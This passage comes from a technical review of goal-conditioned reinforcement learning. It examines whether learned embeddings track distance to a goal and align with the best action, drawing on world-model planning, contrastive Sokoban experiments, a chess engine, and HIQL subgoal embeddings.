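|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.50, 90.4% |

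SCALE's high correlations are expected, since it trained on nearly the same quantity, but they show that the effect carries over to new images. More interestingly, SCALE planned better than LeWM on all five tasks, and also did so with the other search method, where the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points. It also beat Aux on every task except Push-T. SCALE and Aux had access to the same variables, so this supports the explanation that better distances helped, at least on Two-Room, where the difference was 9.4 points. Most of the other differences are small for an experiment with two training runs per model.

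Across models, the correlation is a poor predictor of planning success. On Push-T, Aux planned as well as SCALE, although its correlation was 0.18 and SCALE's was 0.77, and DINO-WM planned worst despite a correlation of 0.70. On PointMaze, DINO-WM had the lowest correlation and the highest success rate. This is partly because planning also depends on predicting the outcomes of actions. DINO-WM's prediction error on Push-T, relative to the typical squared distance between outcomes, was eight times LeWM's.

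Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate, with one term for imperfect correlation and another for prediction error. The bound is loose. With 300 candidate plans and an ordinary correlation of 0.99 between the two squared distances to the goal, the first term still allows an excess of 3.5 standard deviations in squared state distance. Researchers therefore can't use the bound to judge whether 0.77 is good enough.

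More weight on the correlation term does not always help either. In single training runs on PointMaze, success rose from 80.2% without the term to 91.7% at a weight of 0.03, then fell to 75.2% at a weight of 1. This may be because the term rewards straight-line distance, which is the wrong target around walls. But on Two-Room, which also has a wall, success kept rising, to 95.5% at a weight of 1. All these tests used goals only 25 steps ahead, where straight-line distance is often a fair approximation of the number of steps.

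### Training the distance on steps

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (January 2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, used step counts as the target instead. Their embedding distance represents the negative of the goal-conditioned value. Training is similar to that of the Hilbert representation of Park, Kreiman and Levine, and doesn't require access to the true state variables.

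The tests took place in a square room with a wall and a door, whose positions varied, and in small random mazes. None of the test mazes had a layout used in training. Each figure in the table is the share of trials in which the planner reached the goal, out of 200 in the room and 80 in the mazes.

| Training | Room, small moves | Room, large moves | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, with a term against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
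| Euclidean distance as value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Quasimetric distance as value | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasimetric version did best in all three settings, including those where the true distance is the same in both directions. Destrade and colleagues suggest that it is more expressive, and Euclidean distance indeed can't represent a ring or a T-junction exactly. The evidence is strongest for the room with small moves. In the mazes, the gap of 9 points over 80 trials is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 8 points, and the Euclidean version did worse than prediction alone.

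Destrade and colleagues don't report how closely the distances match step counts, so the evidence is indirect. They infer from the failures that the learned values are still inaccurate. They expect the errors to be largest for distant states, partly because training rarely samples any given distant pair.

### Embeddings that cluster by wall layout

A network can do very well at its training task and learn almost nothing about distance. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares in a maze. The network learned by contrastive training, in which it must tell the true later state from alternatives, called negatives, that normally come from other recordings.

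Every Sokoban recording has its own arrangement of walls, and the walls never move. The network can therefore choose the right state by matching the walls, without using the positions of the player or the boxes. Its accuracy reached nearly 100% almost at once. In a t-SNE plot, the states from each recording formed a tight, separate cluster, and the rank correlation between embedding distance and the number of steps was low.

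Ziarko and colleagues corrected this by including each recording twice in every training batch, with different states each time. Some of the negatives now have the same walls as the correct answer. A network that encoded only the walls could narrow the choice to two states but would be right only half the time. To do better, it has to encode what changes during the game.

They also explain the correction in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be a state, X₊ a later state and C the wall layout. Since any state already reveals the layout,

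I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

Ordinary contrastive training increases the first term on the right. If all the negatives shared the correct answer's layout, training would instead increase the left-hand side, which excludes information the layout alone provides. For example, suppose X provides 10 bits of information about X₊ and the layout accounts for 8 of them. A network that encodes only the layout would capture 8 bits under the ordinary objective, but none under the objective with same-layout negatives.

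When Ziarko and colleagues added an extra negative from the same recording without also making it the correct answer to another comparison, the method failed in Sokoban. They suspect that the states used as extra negatives drifted arbitrarily far because training only pushed them away. Using only negatives from the same recording also reduced performance.

They correlated embedding distance to the final state with the number of remaining steps, separately for each recording, and averaged over 100 recordings. The correlation must be computed within recordings because an embedding can score well across mazes without tracking distance inside any of them. Suppose half of all pairs of states come from the same maze and half from different mazes, and the pairs from different mazes are assigned the maximum distance because no route connects them. An embedding that placed all states of a maze at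 one point, and all mazes equally far from each other, would get a rank correlation of about 0.93 over these pairs, despite having no information about distance within any maze.

The correction clearly raised the correlation in Sokoban, one of the two puzzles where it also most improved the share of problems solved by search. It helped even where nothing stays fixed throughout a recording. In recordings of a simulated robot hand, the correlation rose from between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the task, to above 0.9. On Rubik's Cube, an agent that always moved to the state with the smallest predicted distance needed 449 moves on average with the correction and 1,830 with ordinary contrastive training.

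Ziarko and colleagues also checked whether the correlation predicts success. They trained 96 small variants for each of three puzzles, and across these variants the correlation and the success rate were themselves correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, a much closer link than in the JEPA study. The puzzles have exact, known rules, so planning involves no prediction error that could weaken the link. The range of variants also strengthens the link, because half of them had layers only 16 units wide, and a network that barely trains will do badly on both measures.

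Even the corrected embeddings rarely solved Sokoban without search. Ziarko and colleagues attribute this to dead ends, such as a box pushed into a corner, that make the puzzle impossible to finish. The correlation would not reveal this weakness because it was measured on recordings of solved puzzles, which contain no dead ends.

### Controls for a claim about distance

The most important comparison for showing that |φ(s,g)| tracks the number of steps to the goal in the U-shaped maze of Hong and colleagues is between states that are equally far from the goal in a straight line but need different numbers of steps. In the simplified maze, halfway up the goal's arm and the top of the other arm are two such states. Computing the rank correlation separately within each band of straight-line distance would keep the many easy pairs from masking errors at the wall. In a narrow band, a network that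 tracked only straight-line distance would have a correlation close to zero.

An untrained network with the same architecture gives a baseline for how much order comes from smoothness alone. Ziarko and colleagues tested one on puzzles, and it solved no Rubik's Cubes. This baseline also helps with correlations and probes, since the effect of training is the difference between the trained and untrained scores.

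Shuffling the goals tests whether the embedding responds to the goal. The researcher computes |φ(s,g)| for one goal and correlates it with the number of steps to another. Suppose that in a corridor, |φ| grew from left to right whatever the goal. Its correlation with distance would be 1 for a goal at the left end and −1 for a goal at the right end, so a plot with only the left-hand goal would look perfect even though the network ignores the goal. The shuffled correlation need not be zero, because nearby goals have similar distances to everything else, but it should be clearly lower than the correlation with the correct goals.

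The researcher should repeat all of this with several random seeds and report every run, including the bad ones. Ziarko and colleagues averaged their main results over five seeds. More images or states can't replace more runs, because even a million pairs from one network give a precise correlation only for that network and don't show how much the next one would differ.

A network trained in a single maze could memorise its distances. Memorised distances would be enough to support a claim about that maze, but showing that the network works out distances from the walls requires testing it in new layouts, as in the tests by Destrade and colleagues. If the correlation dropped sharply in the new mazes, most of the original score probably came from memorisation.

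## Testing whether the best action is the best aligned

The claim that the best action is the best aligned has three versions, and a network can satisfy one but not another. In the first, the best action has the largest dot product with the goal embedding. In the second, it has the smallest angle to the goal embedding. In the third, which applies to models that give every state a position, the best action leads to the next state that lies furthest in the direction of the goal.

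### Dot product, angle and movement

A bilinear value network predicts value as a dot product, so the action with the largest dot product is the greedy action by definition. Checking whether it is also truly the best action tests the network's outputs, and changing coordinates does not affect the result.

The angle ignores the length of the action embedding, so ranking actions by angle can reverse their ranking by value. For example, if the goal embedding is φ = (4, 0), an action with embedding (−0.5, 0) has a value of −2 and lies at 180 degrees to φ, while an action with embedding (−1, 1) has a value of −4 and lies at 135 degrees. The model's greedy action is the first, even though the second is better aligned with φ.

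How easily this happens depends on how close the values are. The cosine is Q/(|f| |φ|), so when values are negative, the better action has the higher cosine only if

|f₁|/|f₂| > Q₁/Q₂

where 1 is the better action and 2 the worse. In the corridor with γ = 0.98, the right and wrong steps have values of −3.88 and −5.71 at four steps from the goal, a ratio of 0.68. The angles therefore give the wrong order only if the best action's embedding is less than 68% as long as the other one. At 100 steps the ratio is 0.994, and an embedding that is 1% shorter is enough to reverse the order. Differences of 1% are hard to avoid in a trained network, so far from the goal an angle test may mostly pick up accidental differences in length. With a single reward of 1 on arrival, the values are positive and the ratio is 1.04 at every distance. The order then reverses if the best action's embedding is more than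 4% longer.

The third version of the claim concerns movement. If an action leads from s to s′, its progress along the line to the goal is

(φ(s′) − φ(s))·(φ(g) − φ(s)) / |φ(g) − φ(s)|

The action that makes the most progress along the line to the goal may not be the one with the highest predicted value. Let φ(s) be at (0, 0) and φ(g) at (4, 0), with possible next states at (1, 0) and (1.2, 2). The second makes more progress along the line, 1.2 against 1, but ends up 3.4 from the goal instead of 3. A model that defines value as negative distance would therefore rank the first higher. This calculation does not apply to the bilinear value network of Hong and colleagues, which has no single position for each state.

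### When heading straight for the goal is optimal

Park and colleagues prove that in their Hilbert representation, every move in the direction φ(g) − φ(s) is optimal if 4ε_e + ε_d is below 1. The *embedding error* ε_e is the largest difference, over all pairs of states, between the true number of steps and the distance between the embeddings. Among the next states at most one unit away, the idealised policy in the proof picks the one that makes the most progress along the line from φ(s) to φ(g). The *direction error* ε_d is the largest distance, over all states and goals, between the embedding of the state it picks and the point one unit along that line.

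The proof relies on step counts being whole numbers. Let the goal be d steps from s and d′ steps from the chosen next state s′. The move is optimal if d′ = d − 1, so it is enough to show that d′ and d − 1 differ by less than 1.

Replacing d′ by the embedding distance from s′ to g, and d by the embedding distance D from s to g, introduces an error of at most ε_e each. We then need to bound how much the embedding distance from s′ to g exceeds D − 1. If D is at least 1, the marked point is exactly D − 1 from the goal, and s′ is within ε_d of the marked point, so the excess is at most ε_d. If D is less than 1, the marked point lies 1 − D beyond the goal, which adds 2(1 − D) to this bound. Since the true distance d is at least 1, the added term is at most 2ε_e. The total is therefore at most 4ε_e + ε_d.

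The overshoot can happen only when the goal is one step away. For goals at least two steps away, the same argument needs only 2ε_e + ε_d < 1.

The condition is still demanding, because it must hold for the worst pair of states in the environment. Discounting alone can violate it. With γ = 0.98, a perfectly trained embedding places states 6 steps apart at a distance of 5.71, an error of 0.29, and at 8 steps the error exceeds half a step. The tolerance for direction also shrinks quickly as the embedding error grows. For a move of one unit, the chosen next state can be up to 60 degrees off the line to the goal if distances are perfect, but only 35 degrees with an error of 0.1 and 11 degrees with an error of 0.2.

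Small errors in distance can also produce large errors in direction. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away but 9.9 units away in the embedding, and the best next state is 9 steps from the goal but 9.1 units from it. Each error is 0.1. If the move to that state is one unit long, the state lies 35 degrees off the line and 0.603 from the marked point. The sum is then 1.003, and the guarantee narrowly fails.

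The idealised policy would still pick the right move here, so a network that violates the condition may still choose well. Every wrong next state is at least 10 steps from the goal, so with errors of at most 0.1 it is at least 9.9 units away. Moving to a state that far away gives at most 0.05 units of progress along the line, compared with 0.82 for the right one.

Park and colleagues did not measure the errors in the form the theorem requires. Their comparison with a second value network gives only a mean squared error, which can be small even when the worst error is large. If one pair in 10,000 is off by 10 steps and the rest are exact, the mean squared error is 0.01. They report no measurement of the direction error.

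The trained policy also differs from the idealised one in the theorem. The idealised policy makes the most progress it can in a single move of limited length, while the trained policy learns to maximise its total progress in a fixed direction over many moves, with no limit on the length of each move. The trained policy may therefore take a detour now to make more progress later.

With two sets of recordings from the large ant maze, the policy reached the goal in 46.0% and 49.0% of attempts when it headed straight there, and in 64.5% and 58.8% when it used the midpoint planner.

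### A chess engine that follows one direction

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, a chess engine that ranks moves by a single direction in an embedding space. Its network turns a chess position into a vector of length 1. The researchers trained it on 5 million positions for which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had estimated the probability of winning. Training pulls together the embeddings of positions whose winning probabilities for White differ by less than 0.05, and pushes other pairs apart.

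To find the direction, Hamara and colleagues averaged the embeddings of positions that White is certain to win, subtracted the average for positions that Black is certain to win, and scaled the result to length 1. They call it the "advantage vector". SOLIS embeds the position after each legal move and computes its dot product with this vector. White prefers a high score and Black a low one. Both vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, and ranking moves by either gives the same best move.

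This tests whether a trained direction is useful, not whether alignment appears on its own, because Stockfish's estimates determine both which positions end up close together and which ones define the advantage vector. But the training does not guarantee that a position further along the vector is always better. If winning probability increased evenly along a 270-degree arc, a position with an 83% chance of winning would score higher than a certain win, because the last part of the arc bends back. Hamara and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a UMAP plot, which cannot rule this out. A rank correlation between score and winning probability would test the ordering directly.

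SOLIS also searches ahead. Its *depth* is the number of half-moves it looks ahead, and its *width* is the number of top-scoring moves it keeps at each level. Hamara and colleagues estimated its Elo rating by playing it against Stockfish 16, which had 50 milliseconds per move and a capped rating. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. At depth 5, SOLIS's estimated rating was above 2500.

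Search accounts for a large part of that figure. *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (Hamara, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the engine, which also ranked moves by their cosine with an advantage vector. With a search width of 3, its estimated rating rose from 2115 at depth 2 to 2593 at depth 6. On the Elo scale, that 478-point difference gives the deeper search an expected score of 94% against the shallower one.

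The smallest setting for SOLIS is a depth of 2 and a width of 1. According to the description of the search, a width of 1 keeps only the best-aligned first move, so looking further ahead cannot change which move the engine plays. This setting is the closest thing to a test of the geometry alone. The larger of the two networks scored 55 points in 100 games against Stockfish capped at 1500, 50 points against a cap of 1800, and between 53 and 58 at the five caps in between.

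These scores vary too little with opponent strength to give a reliable rating. A player who scores 50% against an 1800-rated opponent should score about 85% against one rated 1500. The result against the 1500 cap suggests a rating of about 1535, while the result against the 1800 cap suggests 1800.

The same problem affects the apparent benefit of depth. With a width of 2, SOLIS scored 55, 56 and 56 points against the 2100 cap at depths 3, 4 and 5. The deeper versions generally faced higher caps, so some of their higher ratings may reflect the choice of opponents. The results still show that the best-aligned move is often a good one, since an engine that played poor moves could not compete with any of these opponents.

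Hamara and colleagues also played SOLIS, with a width of 3, against Stockfish at equal depth and with no rating cap. Each match had 200 games, with half a point for a draw. They used two scoring rules, one of which subtracts the average embedding of Black's wins before taking the dot product. By their formula, this subtraction lowers every score by the same constant and so doesn't change the ranking of moves. The two matches in each cell of the table are therefore effectively repeats.

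| Network | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (41 million parameters) | 106 and 98 | 109 and 108 | 107.5 and 110 |
| Smaller (0.8 million parameters) | 108 and 105 | 85 and 91 | 101 and 113 |

SOLIS scored more than half the points in 9 of the 12 matches, mostly by small margins. The smaller network's two results at depth 5 differ by 12 points, which gives an idea of how much chance affects the results.

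A depth of 5 is a severe restriction for Stockfish, which normally searches much deeper. Hamara and colleagues argue that SOLIS makes up for a narrow search with better representations, citing its maximum of 364 positions at depth 5. But Stockfish averaged 338 at that depth, so SOLIS did not search fewer even by this count. The count also includes only the positions that SOLIS keeps. It has to embed every legal move to find the top three, which comes to about 3,600 embeddings at depth 5 if each position has 30 legal moves.

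The advantage vector contains little information about distance. A forced checkmate in one move and one in 20 moves both have a winning probability of 1, so SOLIS has no basis for choosing the faster one. In one game it had many winning continuations for several moves in a row and still drew.

### Training angles to follow value

Orfanoudakis and Vergara (2026), in *SAVGO*, train the angles between actions to reflect differences in value. Their method learns an embedding for each state-action pair. For two pairs i and j, the target for the cosine is

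1 − 2Δ^λ, with Δ = |Qᵢ − Qⱼ|/β, capped at 1

where β sets the scale and λ the shape of the relation. With λ = 1, two actions of equal value should point the same way, a gap of a quarter of β should put them 60 degrees apart, and a gap of β or more should make them opposite.

In SAVGO, the cosine compares actions with each other instead of with a goal, and it does not indicate which of two actions is better. If the current action has a value of 10, actions worth 8 and 12 have the same target cosine with it, so SAVGO needs its critic to tell them apart. To improve the policy, SAVGO samples 64 to 256 candidate actions, scores each one with the critic, and averages the scores, giving more weight to candidates with a higher cosine to the policy's own action. The policy then learns to output actions for which this average is high.

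Orfanoudakis and Vergara tested SAVGO on nine simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each, and recorded the best score during training. On Humanoid, a walking task with many joints, SAVGO scored 7,687, compared with 6,330 for the best of four established methods. It also scored highest on two other walking robots, but on HalfCheetah it scored 10,545, while the best established method scored 12,114.

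To measure how much the trained geometry contributes, they froze the embedding network so that its angles were never trained to follow value. The score fell by about a fifth on both tasks, to 6,241 on Humanoid and 8,466 on HalfCheetah. The trained angles thus account for the lead on Humanoid, but most of the performance does not depend on them. Even an untrained network tends to give similar actions similar embeddings, which may be enough for a useful local average.

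In another test they gave all candidates equal weight, and learning collapsed. They take this to confirm that the geometric weighting matters, but the result is hard to interpret. If training treats the candidates as fixed samples, an equally weighted average does not depend on the policy's action, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

The best results came with λ between about 1 and 1.5. Orfanoudakis and Vergara suggest that a larger λ blurs the differences between good actions. A larger λ can also produce impossible targets. With λ = 2, three actions whose values are 0, β/2 and β should have angles of 60 degrees between neighbours and 180 degrees between the outer two. No three vectors can satisfy this, because the angle between the outer two can be at most the sum of the other two angles, which is 120 degrees.

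### Training paths to bend less

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, work with the angle between successive steps. Their model, like the JEPA models above, predicts how actions will change an image's embedding. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three consecutive embeddings in a recording, training adds the penalty

1 − cos(z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂)

which is zero if the path continues in a straight line. If a whole shortest path is straight, its first step points exactly at the goal, so the best action also makes the most direct progress.

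Nearly straight steps do not guarantee that the best action is the best aligned. A cosine of 0.99 between successive steps allows a bend of 8 degrees. If a path of 20 equal steps bends by that much in the same direction each time, its first step is 77 degrees off the line from start to finish. The straight direction to the goal is then almost useless for choosing the first action, even though the average cosine between successive steps is 0.99.

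Some bends are also impossible to remove. An agent that steps right and then left returns to the same state, so its second step in the embedding is the exact reverse of the first. Recordings with a lot of backtracking therefore keep the penalty above some minimum, however good the embedding is.

Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about planning by gradient descent, which adjusts a sequence of actions little by little to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. This is slow when the error changes steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the *condition number* measures that imbalance. They assume that the next embedding is Az + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices, z is the current embedding and a is the action. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, the condition number for a plan of K steps is at most

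κ(B)² ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(K−1))

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. With five steps, the second factor is about 5 for ε = 0.1 and 6,561 for ε = 0.5. The theorem explains why a nearly straight embedding can make planning easier, but real networks are not linear, and faster optimisation does not imply that the best action is the best aligned.

Wang and colleagues compared their model with DINO-WM on two mazes, a room with a wall, and the block-pushing task Push-T, using the same simple gradient-based planner for both models. They report that success improved by 20 to 60% when the agent carried out a whole plan without correction, and by 20 to 30% when it replanned along the way. In a U-shaped maze, they coloured each position by its embedding distance to one target. After straightening, the colours followed the path around the wall. These results suggest that straightening improves distances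 and planning, but the tests did not measure how often the best action points most directly at the goal.

### A stronger test

A direct test of alignment requires a best action that is computed independently of the network. In the maze experiment of Hong and colleagues, the best action came from the network itself. In a grid maze, the step counts from breadth-first search give the exact value of every action. With continuous actions, a researcher can sample 1,000 of them, simulate each for one step, and pick the one that leaves the shortest remaining path, as computed on a fine map.

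The researcher then ranks all the actions by dot product, by cosine and, if the model assigns positions to states, by progress along the line to the goal. Several actions can be equally good, as when the goal is diagonally across an open room, so any of them should count as correct. The next table shows why all the rankings are needed. In this example, the agent is four steps from the goal in the corridor, γ is 0.98 and the goal embedding is (4, 0).

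| Action | True value | Action embedding | Predicted value | Angle to goal | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right | −3.9 | (−0.97, 0) | −3.9 | 180° | 0 |
| Stay put | −4.8 | (−1.2, 0.9) | −4.8 | 143° | 0.9 |
| Step left | −5.7 | (−1.43, 1.43) | −5.7 | 135° | 1.8 |

The network predicts every value correctly, but ranking the actions by angle reverses their correct order. An agent that took the best-aligned action would step away from the goal.

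The last column is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the chosen one. Unlike the share of correct choices, it shows how much a mistake matters. Suppose one network's best-aligned action is correct in 90% of states and loses 0.01 in the rest, while another network's is correct in 95% of states but leads into a dead end in the rest, losing 10. The second network is correct more often, but its average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.001 for the first.

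Discounting makes the same mistake look smaller when the goal is far away, so the researcher should also report how many extra steps mistakes add, separately for near and distant goals.

Losses in single states add up over a trip. In a deterministic environment, the total shortfall from following the geometry is exactly

L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …

where Lₜ is the value lost at step t. The states that the agent actually visits therefore matter more than an average over the whole map. If the best-aligned action is correct in 99 of 100 corridor cells but points backwards in cell 50, an agent that has to pass cell 50 will step back and forth for ever. The researcher can catch such failures by letting the agent follow the best-aligned action all the way and counting how often it arrives.

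Comparing the best action with one random action, as in the maze plot, is a much weaker test. Even if the best action is better aligned than a random one 95% of the time, 50 out of 1,000 random actions would on average be better aligned than the best action. The best-aligned action could therefore be the wrong one in almost every state.

Interpreting the size of a cosine also requires a baseline. In 16 dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25. About 4% of these cosines are above 0.5 or below −0.5. Among 1,000 random directions, the one best aligned with a given goal embedding typically has a cosine of about 0.7. A high cosine for the best-aligned of many actions is therefore not by itself evidence of learning.

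These figures are only a rough guide, because trained embeddings do not spread evenly over all directions. If they vary in only two of the 16 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.71. If all the action embeddings share a large common component, their cosines with a goal embedding will cluster around a number other than 0. A better baseline is the set of cosines between the same goal embedding and the embeddings of all the other actions in the same state.

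As with distance, the researcher should repeat the test for several goals, because a network in which "step right" is always the best aligned action would get a perfect score in a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end.

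## Why tracking distance is not enough to choose an action

A goal embedding can represent the distance to the goal perfectly and still be useless for choosing an action. Hyeon and colleagues show this with an agent that can step one cell left or right along a number line. If the agent is on cell 3, goals on cells 2 and 4 are both one step away, so both have a value of −1, but the agent must step left to reach cell 2 and right to reach cell 4.

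Suppose an agent is at position s = 3 and its goal g is on either cell 4 or cell 2. One possible goal embedding is the single number s − g, which is −1 for the goal on cell 4 and 1 for the goal on cell 2. Another is |s − g|, which is 1 for both. Either number determines the value exactly, at any distance. But a policy that receives only its own position and |s − g| gets the same input for both goals, so it cannot act correctly for both. |s − g| would still get a rank correlation of 1 in a check of length against distance, because its length is the number of steps to the goal.

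An agent that could compute |s − g| at the neighbouring cells would find 0 on one side and 2 on the other, and would know which way to go. A policy cannot make this comparison if its only information about the goal is one embedding, computed at the current state.

The HIQL agent of Park and colleagues has two policies. The planner takes the final goal and outputs the embedding of an intermediate state, called a subgoal. The controller takes the current state and this embedding and outputs an action. The embedding comes from the value network. According to Hyeon and colleagues, the theoretical argument for HIQL concerns an embedding of the goal alone, φ(g), but the working version uses φ(s,g), following the bilinear value network of Hong and colleagues. On the number line, φ(g) must differ between cells 2 and 4 because it has to give the right value from every cell, whereas φ(s,g) only has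 to give the right value at s, for which the distance |s − g| is enough.

### Value sufficiency and action sufficiency

Let S be the state, G the goal, A an optimal action, V the value and Z the embedding φ(S,G). The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | W) is how much someone who already knows W learns about X from Y.

An embedding is *value-sufficient* if the goal reveals nothing more about the value once the state and the embedding are known:

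I(V; G | S, Z) = 0

It is *action-sufficient* if the same holds for the optimal action:

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

These quantities, which we can call the value gap and the action gap, measure how much information the embedding has lost. If the goals on cells 2 and 4 are equally likely, |s − g| has a value gap of 0 and an action gap of 1 bit. Both gaps are 0 for s − g.

The action gap limits what any policy can achieve with the embedding. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error by the average KL divergence between the optimal action probabilities and the policy's own. They prove that this error equals the modelling error, which better training can remove, plus the action gap, which no amount of training or data can remove. With |s − g|, the best a policy can do for these two goals is to choose left and right with equal probability, which leaves an error of 1 bit.

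For a value-sufficient embedding, they split the action gap further:

action gap = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the value is known. The second is the part of that uncertainty that the embedding resolves. For example, suppose an agent on an open grid has four equally likely goals, each one step away in a different direction. All four have the same value, so knowing it leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the action. An embedding that stores the value and whether the goal lies on the horizontal or vertical axis resolves 1 bit, which leaves an action gap of 1 bit.

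Predicting values accurately does not constrain the second term. A network can reach zero value error whether its embedding resolves all of the remaining uncertainty about the action or none of it.

### The Discrete Cube

To compute these quantities exactly, Hyeon and colleagues built a small world called the Discrete Cube. An agent on a 4 by 4 grid with a red cube and a blue cube can move in four directions, pick up a cube and put one down. Each goal is to leave one of the cubes in a particular cell. There are 4,352 reachable states and 32 goals, few enough for breadth-first search to find every distance and every optimal action. The value here is minus the number of steps.

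They compared four reference embeddings, which they wrote by hand instead of training.

| Embedding | What it keeps | Value gap | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | What the agent holds, which cube to move, and the offsets from agent to cube and from cube to goal | 0 | 0 |
| Signs | The same, but only the sign of each offset | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances | What the agent holds, and the distances from agent to cube and from cube to goal | 0 | 0.08 |
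| Value only | The value | 0 | 0.23 |

For each embedding, the agent followed a "mixed policy", which averages the optimal actions for all the goals that share the current embedding. On the number line with |s − g|, this policy would move left or right with equal probability. Each agent attempted each of 600 tasks 50 times and was allowed up to six steps more than the shortest solution, with a maximum of 30. Agents succeeded with the full and signs embeddings. They often failed with the value-only embedding, and did better with the distances embedding, though their success was still limited.

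Signs are enough to choose an action because the agent recomputes them after every move. If it is carrying the correct cube and the goal is up and to the right, both "up" and "right" are optimal, whether the goal is one cell away or three. When the agent reaches the goal's column, the horizontal sign becomes 0 and it stops moving sideways. Choosing a move never requires the remaining distance, so an embedding that predicts values poorly can be nearly perfect for control.

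Exact positions matter only in rare cases. Suppose the agent holds the blue cube but has to deliver the red one, which is two cells away. Normally it can put the blue cube down where it is or one cell further on, and the total number of steps is the same. But if the cell in between is the goal, it has to put the blue cube down immediately to keep the goal free. Choosing actions by the sign of the offset also works only because the floor is open. In a maze, the sign of the offset to a goal behind a wall would often point the agent the wrong way.

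The distances embedding does better than the value alone because the agent can see where both cubes are. For example, a red cube might be one step away and have to travel four cells, while a blue cube is three steps away and has to travel two. Either task takes seven steps, including picking up and putting down, so the value is the same, but the agent can tell from the distance to the cube which one to fetch. This advantage disappears once the agent is holding the cube, because the embedding doesn't distinguish between goals at the same distance.

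Hyeon and colleagues also generated 2,000 random embeddings from features like these, and found that success followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap. Part of this agreement is built in, because the action gap is the average divergence between the optimal policy and the mixed policy, which is the one they tested. They point out that any correlation depends on which embeddings are in the collection, and they claim only that shrinking the value gap does not force the action gap to shrink, which the table is enough to establish.

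### Embeddings trained on values and on actions

To fix this problem in HIQL, Hyeon and colleagues propose training the goal embedding together with the controller, so that the embedding learns whatever helps to predict good actions. They prove that the action gap is then at most the amount by which the controller's training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5 and the controller reaches 0.6, the action gap is at most 0.1. The proof assumes that the recorded actions come from an optimal policy. Those in real recordings do not, so training gives more weight to actions that led to higher values. Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge that limited data may make results in practice differ more from the theory.

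They compared the two embeddings on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that learn from fixed recordings. In most of the tasks below, a robot arm moves two, three or four cubes. The "noisy" recordings come from a less skilful demonstrator. The last column shows the better result from two agents that don't use subgoals.

| Task | HIQL, trained on values | HIQL, trained on actions | Best without subgoals |
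|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Three cubes | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Four cubes | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Three cubes, noisy | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Four cubes, noisy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Scene with everyday objects | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Cube, from images | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Scene, from images | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The action-trained embedding did better on every task. The differences are large compared with the variation between training runs, except on two cubes with noisy recordings. Each image-based result comes from three runs, and each of the others comes from eight. On the easiest task, an agent without subgoals beat both versions of HIQL by a wide margin, so a better embedding did not make up for whatever HIQL loses there by planning in two stages.

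The value network's order consistency was high on the cube tasks despite the weakness of its embedding, because order consistency is measured along an optimal route to a fixed goal. The failure on the number line appears when the agent stays put and the goal changes, so a network that used |s − g| would still have an order consistency of 100%.

Action sufficiency alone does not guarantee success either. The raw subgoal is action-sufficient because it leaves out no information, yet HIQL solved only 23% of the three-cube tasks when using it without an embedding. With an embedding trained to reconstruct the raw subgoal, HIQL solved 24%. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the planner, which has to predict the subgoal's irrelevant details along with the relevant ones.

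The planner predicted the action-trained embedding more accurately, with a squared error of 0.45 on the three-cube task, compared with 0.66 for the value-trained embedding. Errors in two different embeddings are hard to compare, though, because an embedding that mapped every goal to the same point would have an error of zero. Hyeon and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general guarantee. Easier planning may explain part of the higher success rates in the table, but it does not explain the earlier test with perfect subgoals, which did not use the planner and in which the action-trained embedding still performed clearly better.

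Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar design separately. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that two subgoals can have similar values but require entirely different actions, and they too train the subgoal embedding with the controller. They report better results than HIQL-style agents on complex tasks, but they also gave the planner and the controller separate value functions, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of the embedding alone.

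### When the network predicts Q

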